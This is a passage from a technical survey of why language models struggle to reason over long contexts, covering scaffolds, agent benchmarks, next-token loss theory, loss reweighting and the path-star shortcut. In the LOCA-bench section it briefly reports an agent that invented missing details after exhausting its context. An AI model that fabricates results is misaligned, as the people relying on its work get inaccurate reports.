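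Depth can't be the whole reason that written steps help, because switching off reasoning also made Opus 4.6 much worse at finding five words in alphabetical order, a task with hardly any depth. *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Models that were nearly perfect at standard retrieval failed at some other basic retrieval tasks, and prompts that guided them through enough steps largely fixed this.

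The argument about Faye and Xavier may explain why written steps help. In one pass, each layer can bring only a limited number of bits from the text to the position where the answer has to appear. Each written token gets its own queries and its own share of attention, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens can collect up to 1,000 times as much. The model can also look for one thing at a time. To list the exchanges in order, it can look for the first, write it down and then look for the next.

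Written steps only help if the model writes enough. On the deepest ProloNg problems, four of the models wrote too little to list the rules and facts for even one proof. Each extra step can also introduce a mistake.

### Recursive Language Models

A scaffold applies the same approach to reading. The software lets the model read part of the input, save what it found and go back for more, instead of giving it the whole input at once. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such methods as rules for what the model sees at each step. Retrieval, sliding windows and summaries are examples. In a recursive model, each subproblem gets a fresh context, and only its answer returns to the main context.

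In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab built a general version, which works as follows:

1. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only a short description, including the input's length and its first few characters.
2. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, for example to print a page or search for a word.
3. The session runs the code and returns a shortened printout, so a careless command can't flood the context window.
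4. The code can also call a language model on any piece of the text, as often as needed, and save the answers in variables.
5. The cycle repeats until the code sets a variable called Final, whose content becomes the answer.

To answer the question about the key, the model could pass each chapter to a separate call with the instruction "List who exchanges tins with whom." A few lines of Python could then apply the exchanges in order. The calls would fail if the instruction were "Say whether the key changes hands", because chapter 17 mentions only tins.

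The table compares GPT-5 reading the input directly with GPT-5 in the scaffold, where the cheaper GPT-5-mini handles the extra calls. Scores are out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets.

| Task | Input tokens | Direct read | Scaffold without extra calls | Scaffold with extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
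| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 (input too long) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Oolong | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| Oolong, pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The first two rows mostly show that the scaffold gets around the context limit, because many of the inputs don't fit in GPT-5's 272,000-token window. The Oolong rows are a fairer test of reasoning. On the ordinary version, the scaffold gains 12 points at three times the cost, but that is only six more right answers out of 50. On the pairs version, where the model has to find all pairs of entries that meet a condition, the gain is far too large to be chance, even with 20 questions. Letting the extra calls make calls of their own, down to three levels, raised that score to 76.0.

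The scaffold's cost varied a lot between runs. Its median run was cheaper than the median direct read, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. Weaker models benefit less from deeper recursion. Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 on Oolong with one level of calls and 26.0 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's frequent syntax errors.

The scaffold can also help when the reasoning is long but the input isn't. On a benchmark of problems made of interdependent parts, it raised GPT-5.2's average score from 38.7 to 50.6. Chess rose from 36.6 to 93.0, but mathematics fell from 26.0 to 5.6. With hints on how to divide the problems, mathematics rose to 32.0 and the overall score to 65.6, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in choosing a good division.

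*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small replication that ran the scaffold with two other models on 20 questions per condition, found less favourable results. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on Oolong when reading directly and 60.0 in the scaffold. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1, but the zero means little because the model had found answers and failed to give them in the required format. On a simple needle test that both models solved perfectly by reading directly, the scaffold lowered DeepSeek's score by 15 points and increased its time per question from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. With two levels of calls, DeepSeek once answered a question about "magic numbers" hidden in the text by giving the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

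Dividing the input can lose information even when it saves money. *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) assigned a separate agent to each document and had a stronger model combine their findings. On questions over 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of reports and papers, this method scored 58.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0 by reading everything at once. The divided method cost 38% as much. Its agents used a cheaper model and saw only the passages that a search returned, so the lower score isn't due to the division alone. Still, a model that can read the whole input well has less to gain from a scaffold.

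### Agents whose context keeps growing

An agent that uses tools fills its own context window as it works. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests how this affects performance on 15 office-type tasks. In one, the agent has to collect final exam dates from a course website and emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the amount of information in the accounts and files grows from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. A program checks the end result and counts it only if it is entirely right.

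| Model | Success at 8,000 tokens (%) | At 64,000 | At 128,000 | At 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek have windows of 200,000 and 130,000 tokens, so at the greatest length they lost earlier material. Gemini has a window of about a million tokens, so lost material can't explain its decline. But a bigger course website can also have more exams to enter, and a single wrong entry fails the whole task, so success would fall even if the model handled each exam as well as before.

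The agents' mistakes suggest that a full context makes them less careful. Beyond about 96,000 tokens, most of them stopped making more tool calls although there was more to read. One agent looked at the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found none that met the criteria and stopped. Another correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. The early stopping resembles what Rodionov and colleagues saw when they put Shakespeare before maths problems.

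Zeng and colleagues then tested several ways of managing the context at 128,000 tokens. Deleting old tool results or replacing the history with a summary changed success rates by less than three points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, a difference that could be due to chance with 75 runs. When the model instead wrote code to call the tools, so that only the processed result entered the context, success rose from 38.7% to 49.3% for GPT-5.2, from 21.3% to 30.7% for Gemini and from 10.7% to 24.0% for DeepSeek. Opus 4.5 improved from 34.0% to 40.0%, and to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the method.

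A scaffold helps only a model that can use it well, and more elaborate ones can backfire. In Anthropic's Claude Agent framework, Opus 4.5 succeeded only 26.7% of the time. It started many helper agents without giving them the tools they needed, used up its context on their useless reports and then invented some of the missing details. A notes file helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini but not DeepSeek. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may use such features better.

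### Does a scaffold reason over the long text?

One could object that a scaffold avoids long-context reasoning. In the example with the key, the model reads one chapter per call and Python does the updates. The model never has to connect chapter 1 with chapter 28 in a single pass, so success wouldn't show that it can.

The usual reply is that people also reread and take notes. Few readers could say who has the key after reading the novel once, and those who go back and take notes are still reasoning about it. A chain of thought is also a set of notes, so it would be arbitrary to count it as reasoning but exclude a notes file. By the tests of changed exchanges and intermediate results, the model and its scaffold together can reason over the whole novel.

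The reply is convincing for rereading and notes, but less so for code. When Python applies the exchanges, the model chooses the method but doesn't carry out the dependent steps itself. GPT-5 mini did the same on a graph problem that it could solve only with code. People who take notes have usually read the whole book as well. A model that only searches for "tin" would miss an exchange in which two characters swap "tobacco boxes", and its notes would not show that the exchange was missing.

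The scaffold leaves the model's parameters unchanged, which matters for the claim about next-token training. GPT-5 got almost nothing right on the pairs task when it read the input directly, yet it could write a program that divided the task sensibly and completed most of it. So it can't have failed at direct reading because of a general inability to plan, although the scaffold's instructions did include examples of how to divide a problem. A better explanation is that GPT-5 couldn't make so many comparisons reliably in one continuous answer.

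## Does next-token loss reward the use of distant evidence?

Next-token loss rewards the use of distant evidence, but only slightly, because few tokens depend heavily on it and every token has the same weight. This weak reward could add to the problems that diluted attention and a limited number of layers would cause under any training objective.

### What the lowest loss requires

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. The losses of the tokens therefore add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, $q$, gives to the whole text. On average over texts from the true distribution, $p$, this sum is

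$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[-\log q(x_1,\dots,x_T)\big]=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. The divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the extra loss from wrong probabilities, and it is zero only if $q$ equals $p$. A perfect predictor would therefore use distant evidence wherever it changes the probabilities of the next token. If the novel ends with the key in "the tin that now belonged to Dora", a model that hasn't tracked the key gives those words the wrong probabilities, so its loss is above the minimum.

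No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, so the strength of the incentive to use distant evidence depends on how much doing so reduces the loss. Measured in bits, a token's loss falls by one each time the model doubles that token's probability. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a distant chain of steps, and solving the chain makes the right token eight times as probable, a gain of 3 bits. The average loss then falls by 0.003 bits per token. Now suppose "the" makes up one token in 20, and a model raises its probability in those places from 50% to 55%. That lowers the average loss by 0.007 bits per token, more than twice as much.

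The incentive is even smaller in the novel. Knowing that the last word is "Dora" saves 2.3 bits compared with guessing among five characters, or 0.00002 bits per token averaged over the whole book.

Next-token loss still rewards predicting those one-in-1,000 tokens, even though they make up a small share of the average. A trillion tokens of training text would contain a billion of them, and learning to predict "the" doesn't stop a model from learning the chains unless the two compete for the same parameters. But training will probably improve most other predictions first, and the average loss would barely show whether the model had learned the chains.

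### How well a short memory can predict

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that a predictor can have a low average loss without any long-range memory. Their result uses mutual information, $I$, which is the number of bits by which knowing the past reduces the uncertainty about everything that follows. If past and future share $I$ bits, the best predictor that sees only the last $L$ tokens has an average excess loss of at most

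$$\frac{I}{L}$$

compared with the best predictor that sees everything. With $I=100$ bits and $L=1{,}000$ tokens, that is 0.1 bits per token.

The proof is short. Cut the text into blocks of $L$ tokens, and take a predictor that forgets everything at the start of each block. In a block that starts at position $\tau$, its excess loss at token $x_t$ is the information that the earlier text has about $x_t$ beyond what the block has already revealed. By the chain rule for mutual information, these amounts add up to what the earlier text reveals about the whole block, which can't exceed $I$:

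$$\sum_{t=\tau}^{\tau+L-1} I(\text{past};\,x_t\mid x_\tau,\dots,x_{t-1})=I(\text{past};\,x_\tau,\dots,x_{\tau+L-1})\le I$$

Dividing by $L$ gives the average. A predictor that is always given the last $L$ tokens has every token since the start of the block, and usually earlier ones too, so it does at least as well.

The example of the novel makes the result less surprising. A reader who starts the book at chapter 24 doesn't know that Hugh has the key. Once the text mentions it, the fact is in the recent context and helps predict every later mention. Tracking the key from chapter 1 therefore reduces the total loss by at most 2.3 bits, since there are only five possible holders.

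Sharan and colleagues call this "a kind of negative result" for settings like natural language, because it makes average error a poor measure for training or evaluating long-range ability. They suggest scoring a model only at chosen positions, which they compare to testing it on questions instead of running text. They also consider giving more weight to uncommon words, but suspect a similar theorem might hold for that measure.

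The theorem concerns the best possible short-memory predictor, which may be very hard to learn. Learning it by counting takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with $L$. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the number of possible windows of 1,000 tokens has more than 5,400 digits. Under an assumption from complexity theory, Sharan and colleagues show that for some sources no efficient method can avoid this exponential growth. Transformers don't learn by counting windows, and ordinary language is presumably easier to learn than those sources, but the theorem still doesn't show that training will produce a short-memory predictor.

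The other limit is that $I$ isn't fixed for real text. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) found that the information shared by two adjacent blocks of text grows as a power of their length, up to thousands of tokens. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) extended such measurements to much longer texts. It estimates that in old library books, adjacent windows of about 250 tokens share at least 101 bits, windows of about 4,000 share 600, and windows of about 16,000 share 1,282.

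If that growth continued, the two halves of a 100,000-token novel would share roughly 2,600 bits of information. With a memory of 1,000 tokens, the theorem allows an excess loss of up to 2.6 bits per token, which is close to the entire loss of a small language model on books. The guarantee is therefore almost useless for a real novel, and researchers have to measure the value of distant text instead.

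### How much distant text helps in practice

Lufkin and colleagues measured how well four open-weight models predicted a passage when given more of the text before it. Each doubling of the context lowered the loss by less than the one before, but the loss showed no sign of a plateau even at tens of thousands of tokens. By their formulas, going from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens of context lowers the loss by roughly 0.025 bits per token in books.

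Part of this gain could come from a book's topic and vocabulary alone. To check, Lufkin and colleagues cut the earlier text into chunks and shuffled all but the last one. Shuffling made the text less useful for prediction, especially when the chunks were small, even though the words were the same. So the models use something about how distant text is arranged, though this could be much simpler than a chain of reasoning.

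*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual tokens in six books, using three older models. Increasing the context from 2,000 tokens to 64,000 lowered the average loss by only 4% to 5%. Each doubling of the context improved the prediction of 40% to 55% of tokens and worsened that of 35% to 46%, so the gain did not come from just a few tokens that depend on something far back, such as the payoff of a piece of foreshadowing.

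This is compatible with the finding that distant text matters for only a few tokens. Most of the changes are small and many cancel out, while a much smaller group of tokens can still depend heavily on distant text. Nouns, adjectives and the first tokens of words gained the most on average. Tokens also gained more when the added text contained more copies of the phrase they were part of. A name repeated after fifty pages fits this description, and predicting it takes at most a lookup. The gain from distant text therefore mostly rewards something simpler than reasoning.

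Models also learn to use distant text late in training. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) follows a 1.7-billion-parameter model through training. The model's predictions from short contexts soon stopped improving much, while those from contexts of up to 2,048 tokens kept getting better.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer an explanation. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, and the random noise in $P$ tokens of training text shrinks as $P^{-1/2}$. A model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from the noise, so the longest usable distance is about

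$$n^*\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The measured values of $\beta$ are 0.88 for simple children's stories and 0.94 for Wikipedia articles, which means that a model needs about 60 to 75 times as much training data to use text ten times as far back. The theory predicted the improvement of small models well, but Cagnetta and colleagues could test it only up to distances of a few tens of tokens. The theory also applies only to pairs of tokens, and a transformer that has learned to look up a repeated name at a short distance may not need to relearn this for every longer distance.

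### Perplexity and long-context ability

Before good tests existed for very long inputs, researchers often cited a low perplexity on long books as evidence that a model could handle such inputs. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with context windows of more than 100,000 tokens. YaRN had the lowest average loss on 50 books, 1.878 in natural logarithms. But when asked for the name of one person's cat in a list of 3,200, it was right only 6.5% of the time. LongLoRA had a higher loss, 2.002, and was right 48.5% of the time.

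LLaMA2, using only the last 4,000 tokens, had a loss of 1.935. LongLoRA, a version of LLaMA2 with a longer window, had a higher loss even though it could use up to 76,000 tokens. Extending the window evidently made the model slightly worse at ordinary predictions, which cancelled out everything it gained from distant text. Comparing average losses can't separate the two effects.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, tried to separate them by measuring how much each token depends on the long context. Their long-short difference compares two predictions of the same token:

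$$\text{LSD}(x_i)=\log p(x_i\mid\text{all preceding text})-\log p(x_i\mid\text{last }K\text{ tokens})$$

A key token is one that a strong model predicts reasonably well with the long context and much better than with a short one. Fang and colleagues required the long context to make the token at least 7.4 times as probable (a difference in log-probability above 2) and to give it a probability above 13.5%. The short context in their main experiments had 4,096 tokens. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens met the first condition.

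LongPPL is perplexity calculated from the key tokens alone. Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL and ordinary perplexity for nine models on 50 government reports and compared both with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity is better, so a useful measure should have a strong negative correlation with the scores.

| Benchmark | Correlation with ordinary perplexity | Correlation with LongPPL |
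|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.18 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.24 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.27 | −0.84 |

With only nine models, none of the correlations in the middle column is distinguishable from zero. The comparison also slightly disadvantages ordinary perplexity, because losses aren't directly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently. Still, the differences between the columns are very large, and they stayed large when a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, picked the key tokens.

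The result is more informative about retrieval than about reasoning. In LongEval, the model only has to find the line with a given label and repeat the number in it, and most of RULER is retrieval too. LongPPL's way of picking tokens also leaves out the hardest cases. If the model that picks them can't work out that Dora has the key, "Dora" won't become much more probable with the long context, so it won't count as a key token. The nine models are old (the newest are from 2024), and all would do badly on the tests that are hard for current models.

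Averaging the loss can also hide errors. Veličković and colleagues, who tested Gemma on copying strings of zeros, proved this for transformers that copy longer and longer stretches of some string correctly and with high confidence. At every sufficiently large length, such a transformer copies some other string wrongly, yet its average loss on that string is nearly as low.

The proof relies on the fact that changing a very small share of a long input hardly changes the model's predictions. The model therefore treats the second string almost like the first and gets the few differing tokens wrong. The loss on each wrong token can be large but has an upper limit, so the average loss per token shrinks as the string grows. In a text of 100,000 tokens, a single error with a loss of 20 bits adds 0.0002 bits per token. If the model copies the first string perfectly, the training signal from the second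 also shrinks towards zero. These results are for the average over one string, however, and a developer could still train on many strings with the same kind of error.

Veličković and colleagues point out that perplexity can mislead even when a model makes only one prediction, because it measures confidence as well as accuracy. A model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and always gives its answer a probability of 80%, has an average loss of 0.72 bits. A model that is right 88% of the time but always 99% confident has a loss of 0.81 bits, so choosing by perplexity would favour the less accurate model.

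### Giving key tokens more weight

If equal weights are the problem, changing them during training should help. Fang and colleagues tested this with LongCE, which multiplies each token's loss by

$$\min\!\left(\frac{p(x_i\mid\text{all preceding text})}{p(x_i\mid\text{last }K\text{ tokens})},\;5\right)$$

A token that is equally predictable with both contexts keeps a weight of about one, while a token that is much easier to predict with the long context can get a weight of up to five. The model being trained calculates both probabilities itself. The table shows scores after 200 training steps on texts of 32,000 tokens, with the ordinary loss listed first and LongCE second.

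| Model and training text | LongEval | RULER | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, books | 24.0 → 46.0 | 42.7 → 49.7 | 26.9 → 28.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, books, positions extended differently | 26.0 → 42.0 | 35.7 → 36.4 | 25.4 → 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, scientific papers | 14.0 → 16.0 | 51.9 → 58.6 | 23.8 → 25.0 |
| Mistral-7B, scientific papers | 12.0 → 26.0 | 42.9 → 43.5 | 28.4 → 31.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, scientific papers | 14.0 → 18.0 | 52.3 → 62.5 | 28.2 → 28.9 |

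Every score improved, by up to 22 points. The second prediction adds about 80% to the computation, but in the first row LongCE scored higher after 100 steps than the ordinary loss did after 200. The largest gains are on LongEval, the simplest retrieval task. All the LongEval scores are multiples of two, which suggests the test has about 50 questions, so the gains of 2 and 4 points could easily be due to chance. On LongBench, which includes questions about real documents, the gains are between 0.4 and 2.7 points.

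Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, found much smaller effects with a better model. They illustrate their method with *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, in which the name Melquíades returns after an absence of 10,000 tokens. A model with an 8,000-token window can't access the earlier mentions, so it has a higher loss on the first part of the name than a model with a 32,000-token window. Helm and colleagues weight each token by the size of this difference, regardless of which model predicts it better. In the sparse version, the loss excludes the tokens with the smallest differences.

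The method extended Llama-3 8B's context window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, measures how the extension affected the model's abilities on short inputs.

| Training on long inputs | RULER at 32,000 tokens | LongBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 38.2 | 62.3 |
| Equal weights | 87.4 | 44.4 | 63.4 |
| Sparse weights, compared with the original model | 88.8 | 45.1 | 63.7 |
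| Sparse weights, compared with the model itself on a short context | 88.7 | 46.5 | 60.2 |

Ordinary training with equal weights raised the RULER score by almost 21 points, and the best weighting added only 1.4 more. On LongBench, equal weights added about 6 points and the best weighting another 2, but the best weighting also lowered the MMLU score by 3 points. So for this model, most of the improvement came from training on long inputs rather than from the weighting. The model learned to retrieve information over 32,000 tokens with the ordinary next-token loss once its training included inputs of that length.

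Another limit of reweighting is that it works best on abilities the model has already begun to learn. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), which tests a variant of LongCE, points out that a token relying on a distant clue gets no extra weight until the model has learned to use the clue. A model that can already find a repeated name gets a stronger training signal for doing so. But if the model can't do the six updates, "Dora" is about as improbable with the whole novel as with the last few pages, so its weight stays near one.

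### Where the training texts come from

No weighting can help with evidence outside the training window. Developers usually pretrain on fairly short inputs, because long ones take much more compute, and extend the window afterwards. Chapters 23 and 28 of the novel are more than 15,000 tokens apart, so they never appear together during pretraining with a window of 8,000 tokens, and the loss can't reward connecting them at that stage.

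*Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) describes how some developers train models for longer contexts. DeepSeek-V3's context window grew from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. GLM-5's reached 200,000 in several stages, with training on a mixture of real long documents and synthetic data based on agents' work and code repositories. Developers choose the documents in very different ways, and DeepSeek's description doesn't specify a selection rule.

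Long text is plentiful, but it is a small part of what large models train on. Lufkin and colleagues took their library books from Institutional Books, which has 983,004 volumes and 242 billion tokens, an average of about 246,000 tokens per volume. Their scientific documents came from a pool of 22.3 million long documents averaging just under 29,000 tokens. Scheibner and colleagues note that Meta trained the small Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens. That is about 37 times the size of the whole book collection.

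*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) suggests that this scarcity may bias models towards words that fit the local text. It proposes correcting this during generation by raising the probability of tokens that gain from the full context. This can help only if the model has already picked up the distant information but gives it too little influence.

Length alone doesn't make a text useful for learning to reason over long distances. Novelists write for people who don't take notes, so they usually remind the reader of anything important. If Ruth's key mattered to the plot, the author would probably mention at some point that Dora has it, and the model could then predict the next mention from that reminder. Even a million books may contain very few words that a model could predict only by working through six updates internally.

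Researchers have therefore looked for texts with stronger distant connections. *LADM* (2025) selects documents in which a small model's attention links distant passages, and *LongAttn* (2025) does something similar for individual tokens. The *LADM* experiments stopped at 32,000 tokens because longer texts were scarce. Researchers also build long texts from shorter ones. NExtLong, for example, inserts similar but irrelevant passages between the parts of a document, which is close to adding the exchanges that don't move the key.

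*EntropyLong* (2025) describes a method that checks whether the added text helps. It finds a token that the model is very uncertain about, puts a related passage far in front of it, and keeps the passage only if the uncertainty falls by enough. The measure is the relative drop in entropy:

$$\frac{H_{\text{before}}-H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{before}}}$$

Lower uncertainty doesn't always mean a better prediction. In the three models that Hu and colleagues tested on six books, longer contexts made the predictions more confident even when they were wrong. This may be less of a problem with newer models. Lufkin and colleagues tested four models and found that, at every context length, the loss was at most 4% higher than the models' own probabilities implied.

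A more basic limitation is that a prediction can depend on one distant passage without requiring a chain of reasoning. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) observes that training on long documents doesn't by itself ensure that a model uses long contexts reliably. This is probably truer of reasoning than of retrieval.

Developers could write a program that generates texts with chains, such as thousands of stories about exchanged tins that each end by naming the holder of the key. The loss function would stay the same, but predicting far more of the tokens would require tracking something over a long distance. If a model learned to do this, the original failure would have been due to the data and not to next-token loss as such.

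The design of those stories would matter a lot. When Xu and colleagues trained models only on chains of six or more steps, the models never began to learn, because they were rewarded only when the whole chain was right. Naming the holder after every exchange would solve that problem by rewarding each step. But each prediction would then require only the last named holder and one update, so the model might never learn to make six updates in a row.

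## Can training on correct prefixes teach shortcuts instead of planning?

Training on correct prefixes does teach shortcuts instead of planning in some artificial tasks. If the correct text that a model sees in training reveals most of the intermediate steps, as when a story names the holder of the key after every exchange, the model can predict well without learning to work out those steps itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that this can leave a model unable to make the one prediction that all the others depend on.

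Bachmann and Nagarajan worry that training may never produce an accurate next-token predictor. The more common argument is that small errors accumulate as a model writes. It assumes that the model has learned to predict each next token accurately and only slips now and then, so software that checks its output and backtracks might fix the problem. If the model never learned to predict accurately, there is no good plan for such software to find.

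### A graph with three arms

The path-star task tests this on a graph in which several arms of equal length run out from one central node. The input lists the connections in random order, then names the centre and the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to that end.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives a small example with the arms 4→8→2→7, 4→9→1→3 and 4→5→10→6. If the question names 4 and 7, the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. Every example uses new random node numbers, so the model can't memorise which node follows which. The table shows what the model needs for each prediction during training.

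| Node to predict | Correct answer so far | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | Trace the arm back from 7 to 2 to 8 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | Find the connection that starts at 8 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 2 | Find the connection that starts at 2 |

Only the first prediction requires looking ahead. For the others, the model can take the last node it was given and copy its neighbour from the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's cues.

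A model that has learned only the shortcut gives 8, 9 and 5 a probability of one third each at the first node, for a loss of 1.58 bits. It predicts the other two nodes, 2 and 7, with zero loss. Looking ahead would remove the 1.58 bits, so the right solution has a lower next-token loss, but training doesn't find it.

The model has to chain two lookups backwards from 7 to predict 8. If either lookup is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so getting only one right doesn't lower the loss. If a model has to pick each of $l$ lookups from $C$ candidate operations, there are $C^l$ combinations to search. With ten candidates and four lookups, there are 10,000 combinations, and only one lowers the loss.

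Learning to predict node 2 could have helped, because working it out from the target takes only one backward lookup, which is half of the full solution. But once the shortcut predicts 2 perfectly, the model learns nothing more from predicting that node. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that the search could be much shorter if the model tends to repeat the same lookup, which is the right method here, or if it has already learned path-finding from other texts.

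### Accuracy at the level of a guess

When such a model writes its own answer, it should choose an arm at random and follow it correctly to its end. With $d$ arms, it would reach the right end one time in $d$.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: GPT-Mini, a small transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model; and Mamba, a recurrent model without attention. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. The table shows the percentage of completely correct paths. Its last two columns are for GPT-2 Large after two changes to the training. Path lengths include the centre.

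| Arms and nodes per path | Guessing | GPT-Mini | Mamba | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 Large, correct prefix hidden | GPT-2 Large, path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50 | 49.8 | 48.5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50 | 49.1 | 48.7 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10 | 8.1 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
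| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, all three models did about as well as guessing. The results for 20 arms are weak evidence about planning, because the models struggled to fit even the training examples. Mamba failed too, and it doesn't use attention, so attention isn't the cause.

Several checks support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random first node, they followed that node's arm to its end at least 95% of the time, except on the graphs with 20 arms. When given the correct first node, GPT-Mini almost always finished the path, even at a path length of 40, so accumulated errors can't explain the failure.

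They also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, and it did no better than guessing. The shortcut therefore interferes with learning the first node only indirectly, by leaving the model nothing else to learn from, and the first node is too hard to learn on its own.

### Reversing the path or hiding the prefix

The simplest remedy is to have the model write the path backwards, as 7, 2, 8, 4. It can then find each next node with a single lookup, and GPT-2 Large reaches almost perfect accuracy on every graph in the table. The model can evidently learn the right method when it writes the nodes in the order it needs to find them.

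Another remedy is to hide the correct prefix. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced all the answer tokens in the input with copies of one dummy token, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. Copying a neighbour no longer works, because the model can't see the previous node. Where this succeeded, the model learned the path backwards, starting with the last nodes. But GPT-2 Large failed on paths of 20 nodes. GPT-Mini was the only model trained from scratch that succeeded, and it did so only on the smallest graph.

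Hiding the prefix also helped a small model learn three-digit addition from fewer examples, though writing the sum backwards helped more. This is some evidence that the problem extends beyond graphs, but addition is a mild case because ordinary training still worked, only more slowly.

### How predicting two tokens teaches a backward step

Multi-token prediction is a less drastic change, because the model still sees the correct prefix. At each position, it predicts the next $k$ tokens instead of one, and the loss becomes

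$$L_k=-\frac{1}{Tk}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $p_m$ is the model's prediction for the token $m$ places ahead. With $k=1$, this is the ordinary next-token loss. In the example, a model with $k=2$ must predict both 8 and 2 after seeing only 4. After training, it can still write one token at a time, using only the first prediction.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on graphs with two arms and five nodes per path. With 500,000 training examples, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. The model with ordinary training stayed at 50% even with more data.

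They explain this with a simplified transformer of two layers and a path of three nodes, from a start S through a middle node V to an end E. The input lists the connections and then gives E followed by S. The model has to predict V next and, as its extra prediction, E. It learns as follows:

1. The extra prediction uses only the first layer. E always stands just before S, so the first layer learns to copy the preceding token.
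2. The first layer does the same throughout the list of connections. The connection from V to E appears there as "V E", so the vector at E now contains V.
3. The second layer learns to find E in the list and read what the first layer has stored there, which is V.

With ordinary training, the first layer gets its signal only through the second, which at the start averages over all positions. V appears somewhere in the list but never immediately before S, so training pushes the first layer away from copying the preceding token, which it needs to learn to do.

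Huang and colleagues prove this only for the simplified model with some weights fixed, but they found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with five arms.

Multi-token prediction can also help when the shortcut isn't available. In a graph where every node branches, copying a neighbour doesn't give the answer. Models with ordinary training began to learn this task once they had enough data or parameters, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. It also raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% on 3-SAT, where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. On Countdown, which asks for a calculation that turns given numbers into a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

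Training a model to predict further ahead can also teach it false connections. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a tiny linear model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. When the model also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a connection from A to D that was never in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so learning that E comes two steps after A made D, as well as C, more likely as the step after A. In the novel, a similar mistake would be to confuse two characters because both their tins eventually reach Dora.

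### Other ways to learn about the future

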